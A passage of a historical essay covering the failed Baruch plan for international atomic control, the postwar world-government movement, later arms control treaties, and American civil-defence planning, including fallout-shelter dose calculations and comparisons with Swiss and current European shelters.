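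The Acheson-Lilienthal plan stopped well short of world government, since states would have kept their armies and their right to declare war, but it was far more intrusive than anything in the United Nations Charter. Zaidi and Dafoe think people took it seriously because they had just lived through a terrible war, had seen what the bomb could do and were already setting up new international bodies. Even Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, signed the letter recommending the plan as a basis for discussion.

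The hardest problem was how to reach international control from a world in which only the United States had bombs. The consultants proposed moving in stages and left most of the timetable to negotiation. The Americans would reveal some theory at the start and practical knowledge later, and could keep making bombs until an unspecified point. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured its American readers that if the plan collapsed, "we shall be in a favorable position". The State Department published the whole report, so Soviet officials could also read this assurance.

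### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with many friends in Congress, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and allowed him to change it. Truman soon regretted the choice. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction".

*The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Baruch wanted the five great powers to give up their veto over Security Council action in cases involving atomic weapons. He argued that a country might make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, which left no time for long debate. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest he wanted to protect American industry, to reduce the risk to the United States if the plan failed, and perhaps to avoid looking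 like a messenger boy for other people's ideas.

The veto became the main dispute, although it mattered less than either side claimed. The only serious sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war, which other countries could make whatever the Security Council decided.

Critics had a stronger objection to the order of the steps. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the Americans kept their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said that the Soviets' only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of their uranium and of their progress. Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

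Zaidi and Dafoe treat putting control of raw materials first as a feature of Baruch's plan, but the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had also made it "the first job that the Authority must undertake". Baruch made the proposal harsher in tone and harder to accept, but the part that was worst for the Soviet Union was already in it. It is therefore doubtful that the original version would have succeeded even if someone more tactful had presented it.

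### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy theirs within three months of it taking effect. Countries would punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States refused. It would have had to disarm first and trust that nobody was secretly building a bomb, and its leaders thought they needed atomic weapons to deter the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

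Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to pressure everyone else, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development. The complaint was reasonable, but it was probably not the main reason they refused. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the country seemed to oppose all inspection. Within weeks Molotov proposed adding international inspection under the Security Council to the Soviet position, and Stalin agreed. Holloway thinks they wanted a coherent alternative that would deny the Americans any political advantage, and that the proposal does not mean they thought agreement was possible or desirable. In August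 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposals then had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so they had no chance of being adopted.

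Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had several causes and removing one would not have saved the plan. Stalin wanted his own bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American leaders expected their monopoly to last for years, and supported international control only if they had to give up little. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Relations between the two countries were also worsening over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor.

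They admit they are studying a single case, but their judgement is still convincing, because the evidence about Stalin alone would be almost enough to support it. Bohr's approach of 1944 is the most interesting alternative, since it came before Hiroshima had persuaded Stalin to give the bomb top priority. But Stalin had already started a smaller programme, using information from spies, and nothing suggests that he would have welcomed inspectors in 1944. Telling him openly about the bomb might have reduced his suspicion a little and would have given away few secrets he did not already have.

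### The world-government movement at its peak

The failure at the United Nations did not discourage supporters of world government, who had always thought treaties too weak. In February 1947 several American groups merged to form the United World Federalists. By 1949 the organisation had 47,000 members in 720 chapters, according to *Who's Afraid of World Government?* (Wittner, 2009). Forty-five national organisations, including the United Auto Workers, the Young Republicans and the General Federation of Women's Clubs, supported turning the United Nations into a world government.

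According to Wittner, twenty state legislatures had passed resolutions in favour of world government by mid-1949. Wofford and Daley (2014), in *JFK, One World or None*, say more than half of all state legislatures did, but they count from 1941 to 1951 and include resolutions for any form of world federation able to prevent war. In June 1949 members of Congress introduced a resolution making it a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy to develop the United Nations into a world federation. Wittner counts 91 sponsors, all in the House. Wofford and Daley add 21 senators, for a total of 112. The House sponsors included John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford.

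Two months later the Soviet Union tested its bomb. This confirmed what the scientists had said about secrecy and, by their logic, should have strengthened the case for world government, but support collapsed. The Korean War began in 1950, and to many Americans the idea looked utopian or disloyal. Congressional investigators questioned the United World Federalists, Senator Joseph McCarthy attacked them, and several states withdrew their resolutions. Cord Meyer, the Federalists' best-known leader, went to work for the CIA. In 1952 Congress barred funds from any federal agency that promoted world government.

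The Emergency Committee was also winding down. By the end of 1948, it had concluded that educating people about atomic energy was a long-range task "which cannot be solved on an emergency basis". When it dissolved in 1951, Einstein wanted to give its remaining money to the Quakers, who had worked for peace long before the atomic emergency, but the money went to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

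The movement's most serious weakness was obvious before the Korean War. In *World Government*, a critique in a socialist newspaper, Draper (1949) agreed that world government was a fine goal but asked how anyone would persuade Stalin to join. Stalin would have to give up his army and let foreign officials inspect his country and arrest its citizens, and his rule depended on preventing that. The Federalists accepted that a federation without the Soviet Union would be another alliance and might bring war closer, but they planned to form one anyway if Stalin refused. Draper's remedy, socialism everywhere, was no more practical, but the Federalists had no good answer to his question.

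The campaign did little harm because its members used persuasion and could stop whenever they liked. Most of them lost only time. However, one of the most famous supporters of world government had been willing to go to war for it.

### Bertrand Russell's threat of war

Draper accused the philosopher Bertrand Russell of wanting one country to conquer the world and impose a government on it. This was a hostile summary, but it had some basis in Russell's own statements. In October 1945 Russell proposed that the United States lead a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If Soviet leaders refused after having time to think, he wrote, war against them would be justified. In a private letter of May 1948 he predicted that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe in such a war, with terrible results, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting. That November, newspapers reported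 that he had called for an atomic war in a speech at Westminster School in London.

In 1953 Russell said that Communists had invented the story that he had supported a preventive war. In a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had, and said he did not repent of it. He explained that he had expected the threat of war to be enough, but that nobody should make a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

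Russell's defenders, such as the philosopher Ray Perkins, argue that he proposed a conditional threat and never an unprovoked attack. The distinction is fair, and Russell clearly hoped that the Soviets would give way. But it does not excuse much, because his condition was that they join a world confederation, and they fully intended to refuse. The 1948 letter also shows that he had thought about what would happen if the threat failed. The United States had so few atomic bombs in 1947 that Stalin might well have defied the threat.

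Russell's proposal followed naturally from the belief that the only choice was between world government and destruction. Anyone certain that an arms race would destroy civilisation should have preferred a smaller war while only one side had the bomb. But starting that war would have been irreversible, and the larger war it was meant to prevent has not happened. Most of the scientists shared Russell's premise and were too sure of it, but their moral objections to starting a war kept them from drawing his conclusion.

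### Smaller aims

Once both sides in the Cold War had hydrogen bombs, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, Russell changed his approach. He wrote a manifesto asking scientists from both sides to meet and discuss the danger, and Einstein agreed to sign it shortly before he died in April 1955. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the bomb project in 1944, helped Russell recruit other signatories. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto still called for the end of war, but the meetings that followed had more modest aims. The first took place in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences let Soviet and Western scientists work out the technical details of possible agreements in private, before their governments were ready to negotiate.

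The first important treaty was a partial ban on nuclear tests. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and one man died, which made testing a worldwide issue. Linus Pauling in the United States and Andrei Sakharov in the Soviet Union estimated that radioactive carbon from tests would eventually cause millions of serious illnesses. Pauling and his allies collected signatures from 11,000 scientists. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, told Khrushchev in 1961 that most of the planned large tests were unnecessary. According to Sakharov, Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like him.

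In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The scientists had made fallout a public issue, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 probably did more to make the two leaders want an agreement. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and most nuclear tests took place underground after it was signed.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. In the late 1960s the American government planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near several large cities. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, both government advisers, explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could fool the system with decoys. Residents were already protesting against nuclear warheads in their suburbs, and the article gave Congress technical reasons to object.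 The Senate approved money for the first sites only on the vice-president's casting vote. Soviet leaders were at first reluctant to limit defences, and von Hippel partly credits Pugwash and similar meetings with changing their minds. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov said much the same in a report he drafted shortly before his death. Both men took part in such talks and may have overrated them, but the Soviet position did change after several years of discussion.

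The treaty put to new use the old claim that there was no defence. In 1946 the scientists had treated it as a reason to abolish national armies. By 1972 they were arguing that trying to defend against missiles would only provoke the other side to build more, and that both countries were safer if neither could protect itself. They had come to rely on the fear of retaliation, which *One World or None* had described as too weak to keep the peace.

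### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states. Four states had nuclear weapons at the time, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and gave them up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deserves some of the credit. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian plants. In return, they could use nuclear power, and the five countries that already had weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had said that there was "no prospect of security" in such a system of national ownership and international inspection. They were right about its weaknesses. Iraq ran a secret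 weapons programme for years despite inspections, and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb. But the system has worked tolerably well for more than half a century.

It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Some countries had less reason to build bombs because the United States had promised to defend them, and others could not afford to. The low count today does not make Kennedy a bad forecaster, because he gave his number as a warning of what might happen if nobody acted, which is another case of the preparedness paradox. The scientists' influence is harder to trace here than in the treaty on missile defence, although Bohr and Szilard had helped to make the spread of nuclear weapons a matter for diplomacy.

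Several of the agreements that followed have ended. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China is enlarging its arsenal. The 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty remain in force. Arms control has weakened, but it has left the world with roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

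### A false choice, or good luck?

The long period without a nuclear war has two possible explanations. One is that leaders avoided nuclear war without a world government because they understood that it would ruin them, and treaties and telephone links made it easier to avoid. If so, the scientists were wrong to present world government and nuclear war as the only choices. The other is that the scientists were right about the danger and the world has been lucky.

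Supporters of the second reading point to the near misses. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and an officer named Vasili Arkhipov helped talk him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

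These stories are frightening, but they do not show whether deterrence or luck prevented war. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted an attack with only five. Believers in deterrence can say that in each case a person had time to think and good reason not to start a war, while those who credit luck can reply that a different officer might have thought differently.

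A simple calculation helps to show what the peaceful record can prove. Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been the same every year since the Soviet test of 1949. The chance of getting through all 77 years is then:

| Chance of war each year | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

Einstein and his colleagues thought that war was close to inevitable and would come soon. A 10% chance each year would fit that belief, since it makes war about 88% likely within twenty years. The absence of such a war since then is very strong evidence against a danger that large. But we cannot use it to distinguish confidently between a yearly chance of 0.1% and one of 1%, because peace was quite likely in either case. There may also be some survivorship bias, since a sufficiently terrible war would have left few people to study the record.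 The real chance must also have varied a great deal, and was surely much higher in October 1962 than in most years.

The scientists were therefore wrong that the world could survive the following decades only under a world government, and much too sure that war was coming soon. They may have been right that living with nuclear weapons indefinitely is very dangerous. Even a 1% chance each year makes a nuclear war slightly more likely than not within seventy years.

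## Civil-defence planning for nuclear war, 1950 to the present

The atomic scientists warned that no defence could stop enough of the bombs from reaching their targets. American civil-defence planners mostly accepted this and asked how many people could survive an attack. Between 1950 and the 1980s they tried school drills, city evacuation, fallout shelters and a second kind of evacuation. Congress paid for only a fraction of what they wanted.

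The war that civil-defence planners prepared for never came, and hardly anyone credits their shelters with preventing it, so this is not an example of the preparedness paradox. Without a war, nobody can count the lives the plans would have saved, but many of the planners' claims were about physics, so it is possible to work out fairly well what a shelter could have done.

### Drills and evacuation, 1950 to 1960

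The Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the Korean War persuaded President Truman to set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950. Its planners expected atomic bombs to come by aircraft, which radar would detect hours in advance. In January 1952 the agency introduced schoolchildren to Bert the Turtle, a cartoon character who taught them to "duck and cover" under a desk or against a wall when they saw a bomb's flash. Origins' *Civil Defense, Nuclear War, and Duct Tape* points out that Bert never mentioned radiation.

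The agency also wanted to build shelters. Its first budget request was $403 million, including $250 million to begin a national shelter system, but Congress gave it $31.75 million. Blanchard (1985), in *American Civil Defense 1945-1984*, a history written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, puts much of the blame on the agency. Its officials could not say what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it would save, yet they asked for the same sum in each of the next two years. Its director, Millard Caldwell, had also said offhand that protecting everyone would cost $300 billion, and opponents of civil defence used the figure for years.

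Hydrogen bombs made the early plans obsolete, since one could destroy a city. Val Peterson, who ran the agency under President Eisenhower, proposed evacuating cities when radar picked up enemy bombers. He said in 1955 that people in most cities could only "stay and die, or move out and survive". But an American test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 had already spread radioactive fallout over about 7,000 square miles of ocean, and fallout on that scale would have caught fleeing families in their cars. One plan to shelter them was to dig trenches beside the highways and cover them with tarpaper.

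In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could cross the ocean in about half an hour, which left no time to evacuate anyone after a launch. That year the Federal Civil Defense Administration proposed a $32 billion shelter system. The Gaither committee, which also warned that America was falling behind in missiles, recommended spending $25 billion on fallout shelters and estimated that they would cut casualties by nearly half. Eisenhower wanted a balanced budget and calmer relations with Moscow, and he rejected both proposals. The government instead encouraged families to build their own shelters.

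### Kennedy's shelters

On 25 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy told Americans that families beyond the reach of blast and fire could survive a nuclear attack if they had warning and somewhere to shelter. Congress gave him the full $207.6 million he requested, the first time since the Second World War that it had fully funded a civil-defence request. The money paid to survey existing buildings for shelter space, mark it with signs and stock it with food and water.

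Kennedy had also promised to tell every citizen how to protect his family, and this set off a rush for private shelters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* (2014) reports that forty manufacturers sold them, some for more than $4,000, about a year's typical income. A dairy in Nebraska built one for 200 cows. A man in suburban Chicago told *Time* that he would mount a machine gun at the hatch to keep his neighbours out. The quarrel dismayed Kennedy, who said he wished he had never raised the subject. By 1965 there were only about 200,000 home shelters, or one for every 266 households.

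The public programme achieved more. By the time Kennedy died in November 1963, the survey had found 110 million shelter spaces, more than twice as many as expected. Building owners had agreed to let the public use 70 million of them, but the government had stocked only 14 million.

Kennedy also wanted to subsidise new shelters in schools and hospitals. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the money, announced in 1963, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." Most members of another House subcommittee were doubtful or hostile when it began hearings on the subsidy bill that year. After months of testimony they changed their minds, largely because the programme's director, Steuart Pittman, had answered the critics point by point, and the House passed the bill. But President Johnson never told the Senate that he wanted it, and a Senate subcommittee shelved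 it in March 1964.

### Crisis relocation and the end of the programme

Blanchard gives these figures for what presidents asked for and what they got:

| Year of request | Main purpose | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | City shelters and supplies | $403 million | $31.75 million |
| 1961 | Finding and stocking fallout shelters | $207.6 million | $207.6 million |
| 1964 | Expanding the shelter system | $358 million | $105.2 million |
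| 1968 | Continuing the shelter survey | $77.3 million | $60.5 million |
| 1982 | Evacuation during a crisis | $252 million | $147.8 million |

Inflation makes the last figure look better than it was. Even in 1961, the best year for funding, civil defence spending was well under 1% of military spending.

Under President Nixon, the federal civil-defence agency encouraged local officials to prepare for floods and tornadoes as well as war, and it stopped stocking shelters. A strong shelter programme would also have fitted badly with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which deliberately left American and Soviet cities exposed.

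In 1975 the Pentagon returned to evacuation under the name "crisis relocation". City residents would leave for the countryside during several days of rising tension, before any missile launch. The plan was partly meant to let a president respond in kind if the Soviets emptied their own cities to intimidate the United States. President Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years on an enlarged programme, but the House Appropriations Committee said it did not believe crisis relocation would work.

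As late as June 1990, officials still planned to send 45,400 people from the Washington suburbs to Greenbrier County, West Virginia, and expected them to bring their own tents and food. The government had secretly built a large bunker for Congress under a resort hotel in the same county.

Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and FEMA concentrated on natural disasters. Officials now advise Americans to get indoors and stay there after a nuclear explosion, but the country has no national system of stocked shelters.

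### What a shelter can do about fallout

Fallout is dust and debris that a nuclear explosion makes radioactive and throws into the air. A bomb that explodes on or near the ground produces far more of it than one that explodes high above a city. The danger fades quickly at first and then more slowly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion.

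Suppose all the fallout has landed one hour after the explosion, and someone outdoors would then receive radiation at a rate of 1,000 rem an hour. A rem is a unit of biological damage from radiation. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, 450 rem received within about a week kills roughly half of the people exposed. Fewer than 50 rem causes no immediate symptoms but raises the risk of cancer.

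An average home basement has a protection factor of 10, meaning that people inside receive a tenth of the outdoor dose. Piling about 18 inches of earth against its windows and exposed walls raises the factor to about 100. The rule then gives these results:

| Time since explosion | Outdoors | Basement (factor 10) | Basement with earth (factor 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 rem/hour | 100 rem/hour | 10 rem/hour |
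| 7 hours | 100 rem/hour | 10 rem/hour | 1 rem/hour |
| 49 hours | 10 rem/hour | 1 rem/hour | 0.1 rem/hour |
| 343 hours (two weeks) | 1 rem/hour | 0.1 rem/hour | 0.01 rem/hour |
| **Total dose, 1 hour to two weeks** | **about 3,600 rem** | **about 360 rem** | **about 36 rem** |

A person who stayed outdoors would receive 450 rem in about 36 minutes and certainly die. In an ordinary basement, most people would fall seriously ill and a substantial minority would die. Behind earth shielding, nobody would notice any immediate effect.

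Nearly half of the two-week fallout dose comes between 1 and 7 hours after the explosion, so even a poor shelter is worth reaching quickly. The period from 7 to 49 hours is seven times as long, but the dose rate is a tenth as high, so it adds only 70% as much radiation. The next period, from 49 hours to about two weeks, adds 70% of that.

The area in this example is about as contaminated as the worst zone on OTA's map of fallout from a one-megaton bomb. Over a much larger area, the outdoor dose would be a tenth as high or less, and an ordinary basement would save nearly everyone. A wooden house is much less useful because it only halves the dose, according to *Human Radiation Injury*.

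Shelter from fallout also has practical limits. Occupants need water, food, toilets and fresh air for days or weeks. Few homes in the American South and West have basements, and frozen ground is hard to dig. Some radiation danger would remain after two weeks. In the example, anyone who spent the whole next day outside would receive more than 20 rem, and the worst areas would not meet peacetime safety standards for about ten years.

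### Blast and fire near the target

Earth piled against a basement window would do little for people close to the explosion. OTA worked out what would happen if a one-megaton bomb exploded on the ground in Detroit at night, without warning:

- Within 1.7 miles, virtually none of the 70,000 residents would survive.
- From 1.7 to 2.7 miles, the blast would destroy every house and kill about half of the 250,000 residents, mostly under collapsing buildings.
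- From 2.7 to 4.7 miles, it would kill about 5% of 400,000 people at once and injure nearly half. Fires could eventually destroy about half the buildings.
- From 4.7 to 7.4 miles, it would kill very few of 600,000 people but injure a quarter of them.

Fire makes sheltering near the target much harder. It can fill a basement with carbon monoxide or draw out the oxygen, and after the Second World War's firestorms the rubble stayed too hot to bear for days. Survivors with burns would be unlikely to get treatment, because the whole country had specialised beds for only 1,000 to 2,000 severe cases and a single bomb could cause more than 10,000.

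Engineers can build shelters strong enough to survive everywhere except close to the explosion, but these cost far more than fallout shelters. Protecting the cities adequately by including such shelters in new construction would have taken up to twenty years. An attacker could also respond by detonating bombs closer to the ground or using more of them.

Ducking and covering is more useful than its reputation suggests. The Office of Technology Assessment cites evidence that people standing in a house have an even chance of dying at a blast pressure of 3.5 pounds per square inch, while for people lying down the figure is 7. Farther out, the main danger is flying glass and debris. If a one-megaton bomb explodes 8,000 feet up, windows break as far as 11.6 miles away, but severe damage to houses extends only to about 5.9 miles. The area between those distances is about three-quarters of the total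 damaged area. The blast takes most of a minute to reach its outer edge, which gives a child who has seen the flash plenty of time to get under a desk.

### The 1979 study

In the mid-1970s, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger gave senators surprisingly low estimates of the deaths from a limited nuclear war. Physics Today reported that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found the estimates relied on unreasonable assumptions, and that the Pentagon revised them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then asked OTA to study a wider range of attacks on both the United States and the Soviet Union.

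| Attack | Immediate deaths |
|---|---|
| One city, Detroit or Leningrad | 220,000 to 2.5 million, depending on the weapons |
| Oil refineries, with ten missiles | About 5 million Americans or 1 million Soviets |
| Missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | 1 million to 20 million in the country attacked |
| Military and economic targets, with most of an arsenal | 70 to 160 million Americans, or 20 to 40% of the Soviet population |

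The ranges are wide because so much depends on the wind, the height of the explosions and where people are. For the largest attack on the United States, OTA also compared official estimates of what civil defence could achieve:

| Source of estimate | No protection | Existing shelters near home | Cities evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 1977 | 155–165 million dead | 110–145 million | 40–55 million |
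| The Pentagon's civil-defence agency, 1978 | 122 million | 100 million | 20 million |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | 105–131 million | 76–85 million | No figure |

These numbers support the planners' main claim, since every agency thought that shelters could save at least 20 million people. The best results depended heavily on evacuation, which would need several days of warning and a president willing to act on it. An enemy might also target the evacuees. The arms-control agency estimated that 25 to 35 million Soviets would die after an evacuation, but that the United States could raise the toll to between 70 and 85 million by attacking the evacuees with its reserve weapons.

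All these estimates cover only the first thirty days after the attack. Survivors would then be in what OTA called a race to restore production before supplies ran out. If they failed, the economy would keep shrinking and many more people would die. OTA said it could not predict whether they would succeed. In 1983 Carl Sagan and other scientists warned that smoke from burning cities might also block sunlight and ruin harvests. They may have overestimated the cooling, but sheltering in a basement for two weeks would not protect people from famine.

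The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) judged that good shelters and evacuation could save lives, but that results would depend on the course of the crisis, the enemy's targets and "sheer luck". It did not say whether a large programme would be worth the money. It wrote that "no one at all thinks that the United States has an effective civil defense". The country had more than enough marked or potential shelter space for everyone, and plenty of roads, cars and food, but the supplies in the shelters had expired, and officials planned to replace them only once a crisis began.

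### Was it only for morale?

The United States was threatening nuclear war to keep the Soviets in check, and the public had to accept the risk. In *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (1993), the sociologist Guy Oakes argues that civil defence was meant to make this risk tolerable, which was not the purpose officials gave. In his account, planners presented a nuclear attack as a set of manageable problems that ordinary families would train for and survive before returning to their old lives.

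His best evidence is Operation Alert, an exercise the government held annually from 1954 to 1961. In June 1955 about 15,000 federal employees, including Eisenhower and his cabinet, left Washington for secret sites. Officials kept reporters away from those sites and fed them stories from a press centre in Richmond, Virginia. Television executives helped plan the coverage and suggested that Eisenhower speak live from his hideout to show that "the President is alive and working". The next year, a hospital in Canton, Ohio, practised an evacuation with Boy Scouts and Girl Scouts playing the patients.

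Oakes shows convincingly that officials managed the news, but their message was less soothing than he implies. Officials announced that the imaginary attack of 1955 had killed 8.2 million people and left 24 million homeless. In 1956 a Buffalo newspaper's mock front page reported 125,000 dead. Congress also kept refusing to pay for civil defence, which is odd if leaders thought they needed it to make their strategy acceptable. Oakes could answer that films and drills were cheap, and that reassurance did not require real shelters. But a programme designed to calm people can also save lives, and the planners' motives do not change the fallout figures.

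### Did it ever work?

The historian Dee Garrison argued in 2006 that American civil defence never worked. She also thought its exercises helped the movement against nuclear weapons, which drew public attention when protesters in New York refused to take shelter during Operation Alert.

Blanchard replies that civil defence can work, and that every government study from 1945 to 1974 found it could save tens of millions of lives. He argues that the obstacles were social and political. In *Our Missing Shield*, another history written for FEMA, Yoshpe (1981) agrees that thirty years of effort had produced "only a marginal CD program", and mainly blames presidents and Congress. Both men wrote for the agency that ran the programme, so they had an interest in blaming politicians.

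The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Garrison is right about the programme Americans actually had, and Blanchard is right that a better one was technically possible. But a shelter system could not be built without political support, and planners who failed to win it for three decades should have counted that against their plans. Weapons also improved faster than defences, so a system that took ten or twenty years to build had to protect people against the weapons the Soviets would have when it was finished.

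### Who got protected

The US government told families to look after themselves while it built a bunker for Congress and another for President Kennedy near his winter home in Florida. Many families could not afford a private shelter, and tenants often had no yard to build one in.

Black Americans had further reasons for distrust. The NAACP, the leading civil-rights organisation, objected to Caldwell's appointment to run civil defence in 1950 because he was a segregationist. In 1963 the sociologist Nathan Hare warned that crowded Black neighbourhoods in city centres were a perfect target. Public shelters were mostly in the same districts, where poorer people could reach them but blast and fire would probably make them useless.

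Protecting a few officials was defensible, because survivors would have needed some kind of government to distribute food and end the war. Kennedy's administration shifted its emphasis to public shelters after the outcry over backyard ones. Unequal protection is a much stronger argument against leaving shelters to private buyers than against civil defence itself, since more public shelters would have made protection fairer.

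### Did it make war more likely?

Some critics thought that people who believed they could survive a nuclear war would be more willing to risk one. They could cite many statements by Reagan's officials. In 1982 T. K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, recommended sheltering in holes covered with doors and three feet of dirt, and said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it". Evacuating cities was especially worrying, because the other side might take it as a sign that an attack was coming.

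Kennedy gave the critics a good reply in May 1961. He said civil defence could not deter an attack, and justified it only as "insurance" against an accident, a miscalculation or an irrational enemy. Insuring against a disaster does not mean wanting one. Later governments weakened this argument. In 1978 President Carter adopted a policy that civil defence should strengthen deterrence, and Reagan kept it. They were claiming that shelters would affect how the United States and the Soviet Union behaved in a crisis, which is what the critics feared.

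The civil-defence agency estimated that using nearby shelters would reduce deaths in a nuclear war from 122 million to 100 million. But if having shelters also made war 22% more likely, for instance by raising the yearly chance from 1% to 1.22%, the expected number of deaths would be the same as without them. There is no good evidence that shelters had this effect. The American programme was too weak to make anyone more willing to risk war, and the Soviet Union, which employed over 100,000 people full-time in civil defence, never started a nuclear war. Even so, nobody could have ruled out such a small increase in advance.

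The insurance argument is therefore strongest for cheap, quiet measures such as marking basements, storing water and teaching people about fallout. These made little difference to how either government saw its chances in a war, and would still have helped if one had started by accident. The argument is much weaker for mass evacuation in a crisis.

### Uses in peacetime

Civil defence had some value without a war. Towns used its sirens to warn of tornadoes, and its radios, emergency headquarters and trained staff were useful in floods and hurricanes. Officials argued for years about this peacetime role. In late 1975 the White House budget office tried to halve the programme, arguing that it had drifted towards peacetime disasters, which were the states' responsibility. Congress settled the matter in 1981 by allowing local officials to spend civil-defence money on such disasters, provided this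 did not weaken their preparations for war. Spending the money directly on storms would probably have done more good, but sirens and emergency headquarters were a robust choice because they would be useful with or without a nuclear war.

The best evidence for ducking and covering comes from a meteor that exploded high above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013, with the energy of roughly 400 to 500 kilotons of TNT. People went to their windows to look at the flash, and a minute or more later the shock wave blew the glass in. About 1,500 people needed medical attention. Yulia Karbysheva, a teacher who did not know what the flash was, told her 44 pupils to get under their desks. None was cut, but she stayed standing, and the glass severed a tendon in her arm. A single classroom proves little, but Bert the Turtle had described the same danger.

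### Switzerland's shelters

Switzerland went much further than the United States. Since the 1960s it has aimed to provide a shelter space for every resident, and it now has about nine million spaces for about as many people. Most are in reinforced basements under homes and apartment blocks, with heavy doors and filtered air, where families store wine, skis and furniture in peacetime. People who build new houses must include a shelter or pay towards public ones.

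The Swiss avoided the main American mistakes. They made shelters part of ordinary construction, which is much cheaper than adding them later, and kept the policy for decades instead of changing it with each crisis. Their problem was also easier, because a neutral country could reasonably expect fallout from its neighbours' war but few direct hits, and basements protect well against fallout.

Even the Swiss sometimes overreached. In Lucerne they fitted out two motorway tunnels to shelter 20,000 people, but workers struggled to prepare them in a 1987 exercise and had trouble with the enormous blast doors. The city later cut the shelter's capacity to 2,000. Switzerland has shown that a country can build and maintain shelters for everyone, but the system has never faced a nuclear attack, so how many people it would save is unknown.

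### Europe's return to civil defence

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made other European governments reconsider civil defence. In March 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. Germany had given up most of its Cold War shelters, and the 580 or so that remained had room for about 0.5% of its population. In June 2025 the head of its civil-protection office said he wanted to find space quickly for a million people in tunnels, underground stations and car parks.

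Countries nearer Russia have gone further. A Polish law that took effect in January 2025 requires the government to spend at least 0.3% of national income each year on civil protection and civil defence. Since the start of 2026, Polish developers have had to design underground garages in new apartment blocks so that people can shelter in them. Estonia has required shelters in most large new buildings since July 2026.

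These European governments are preparing mainly for missiles, drones and power cuts, and have better evidence to plan from than the Americans had in the 1950s. Ukrainians have sheltered in basements and metro stations since the first days of the invasion, usually for hours at a time and from warheads at least a hundred thousand times weaker than a hydrogen bomb. Such shelters would also give useful protection from fallout. The governments can therefore justify most of the cost by pointing to a danger they can already see, without having to persuade anyone that a nuclear war is coming.

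## Preparing for the Year 2000 computer bug

Engineers who worried about the Year 2000 bug could test a computer by setting its clock forward to 1 January 2000, whereas civil-defence planners could never test their plans in a real nuclear war. In 1993, an American missile-warning system malfunctioned when operators set its clock forward in this way, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*.

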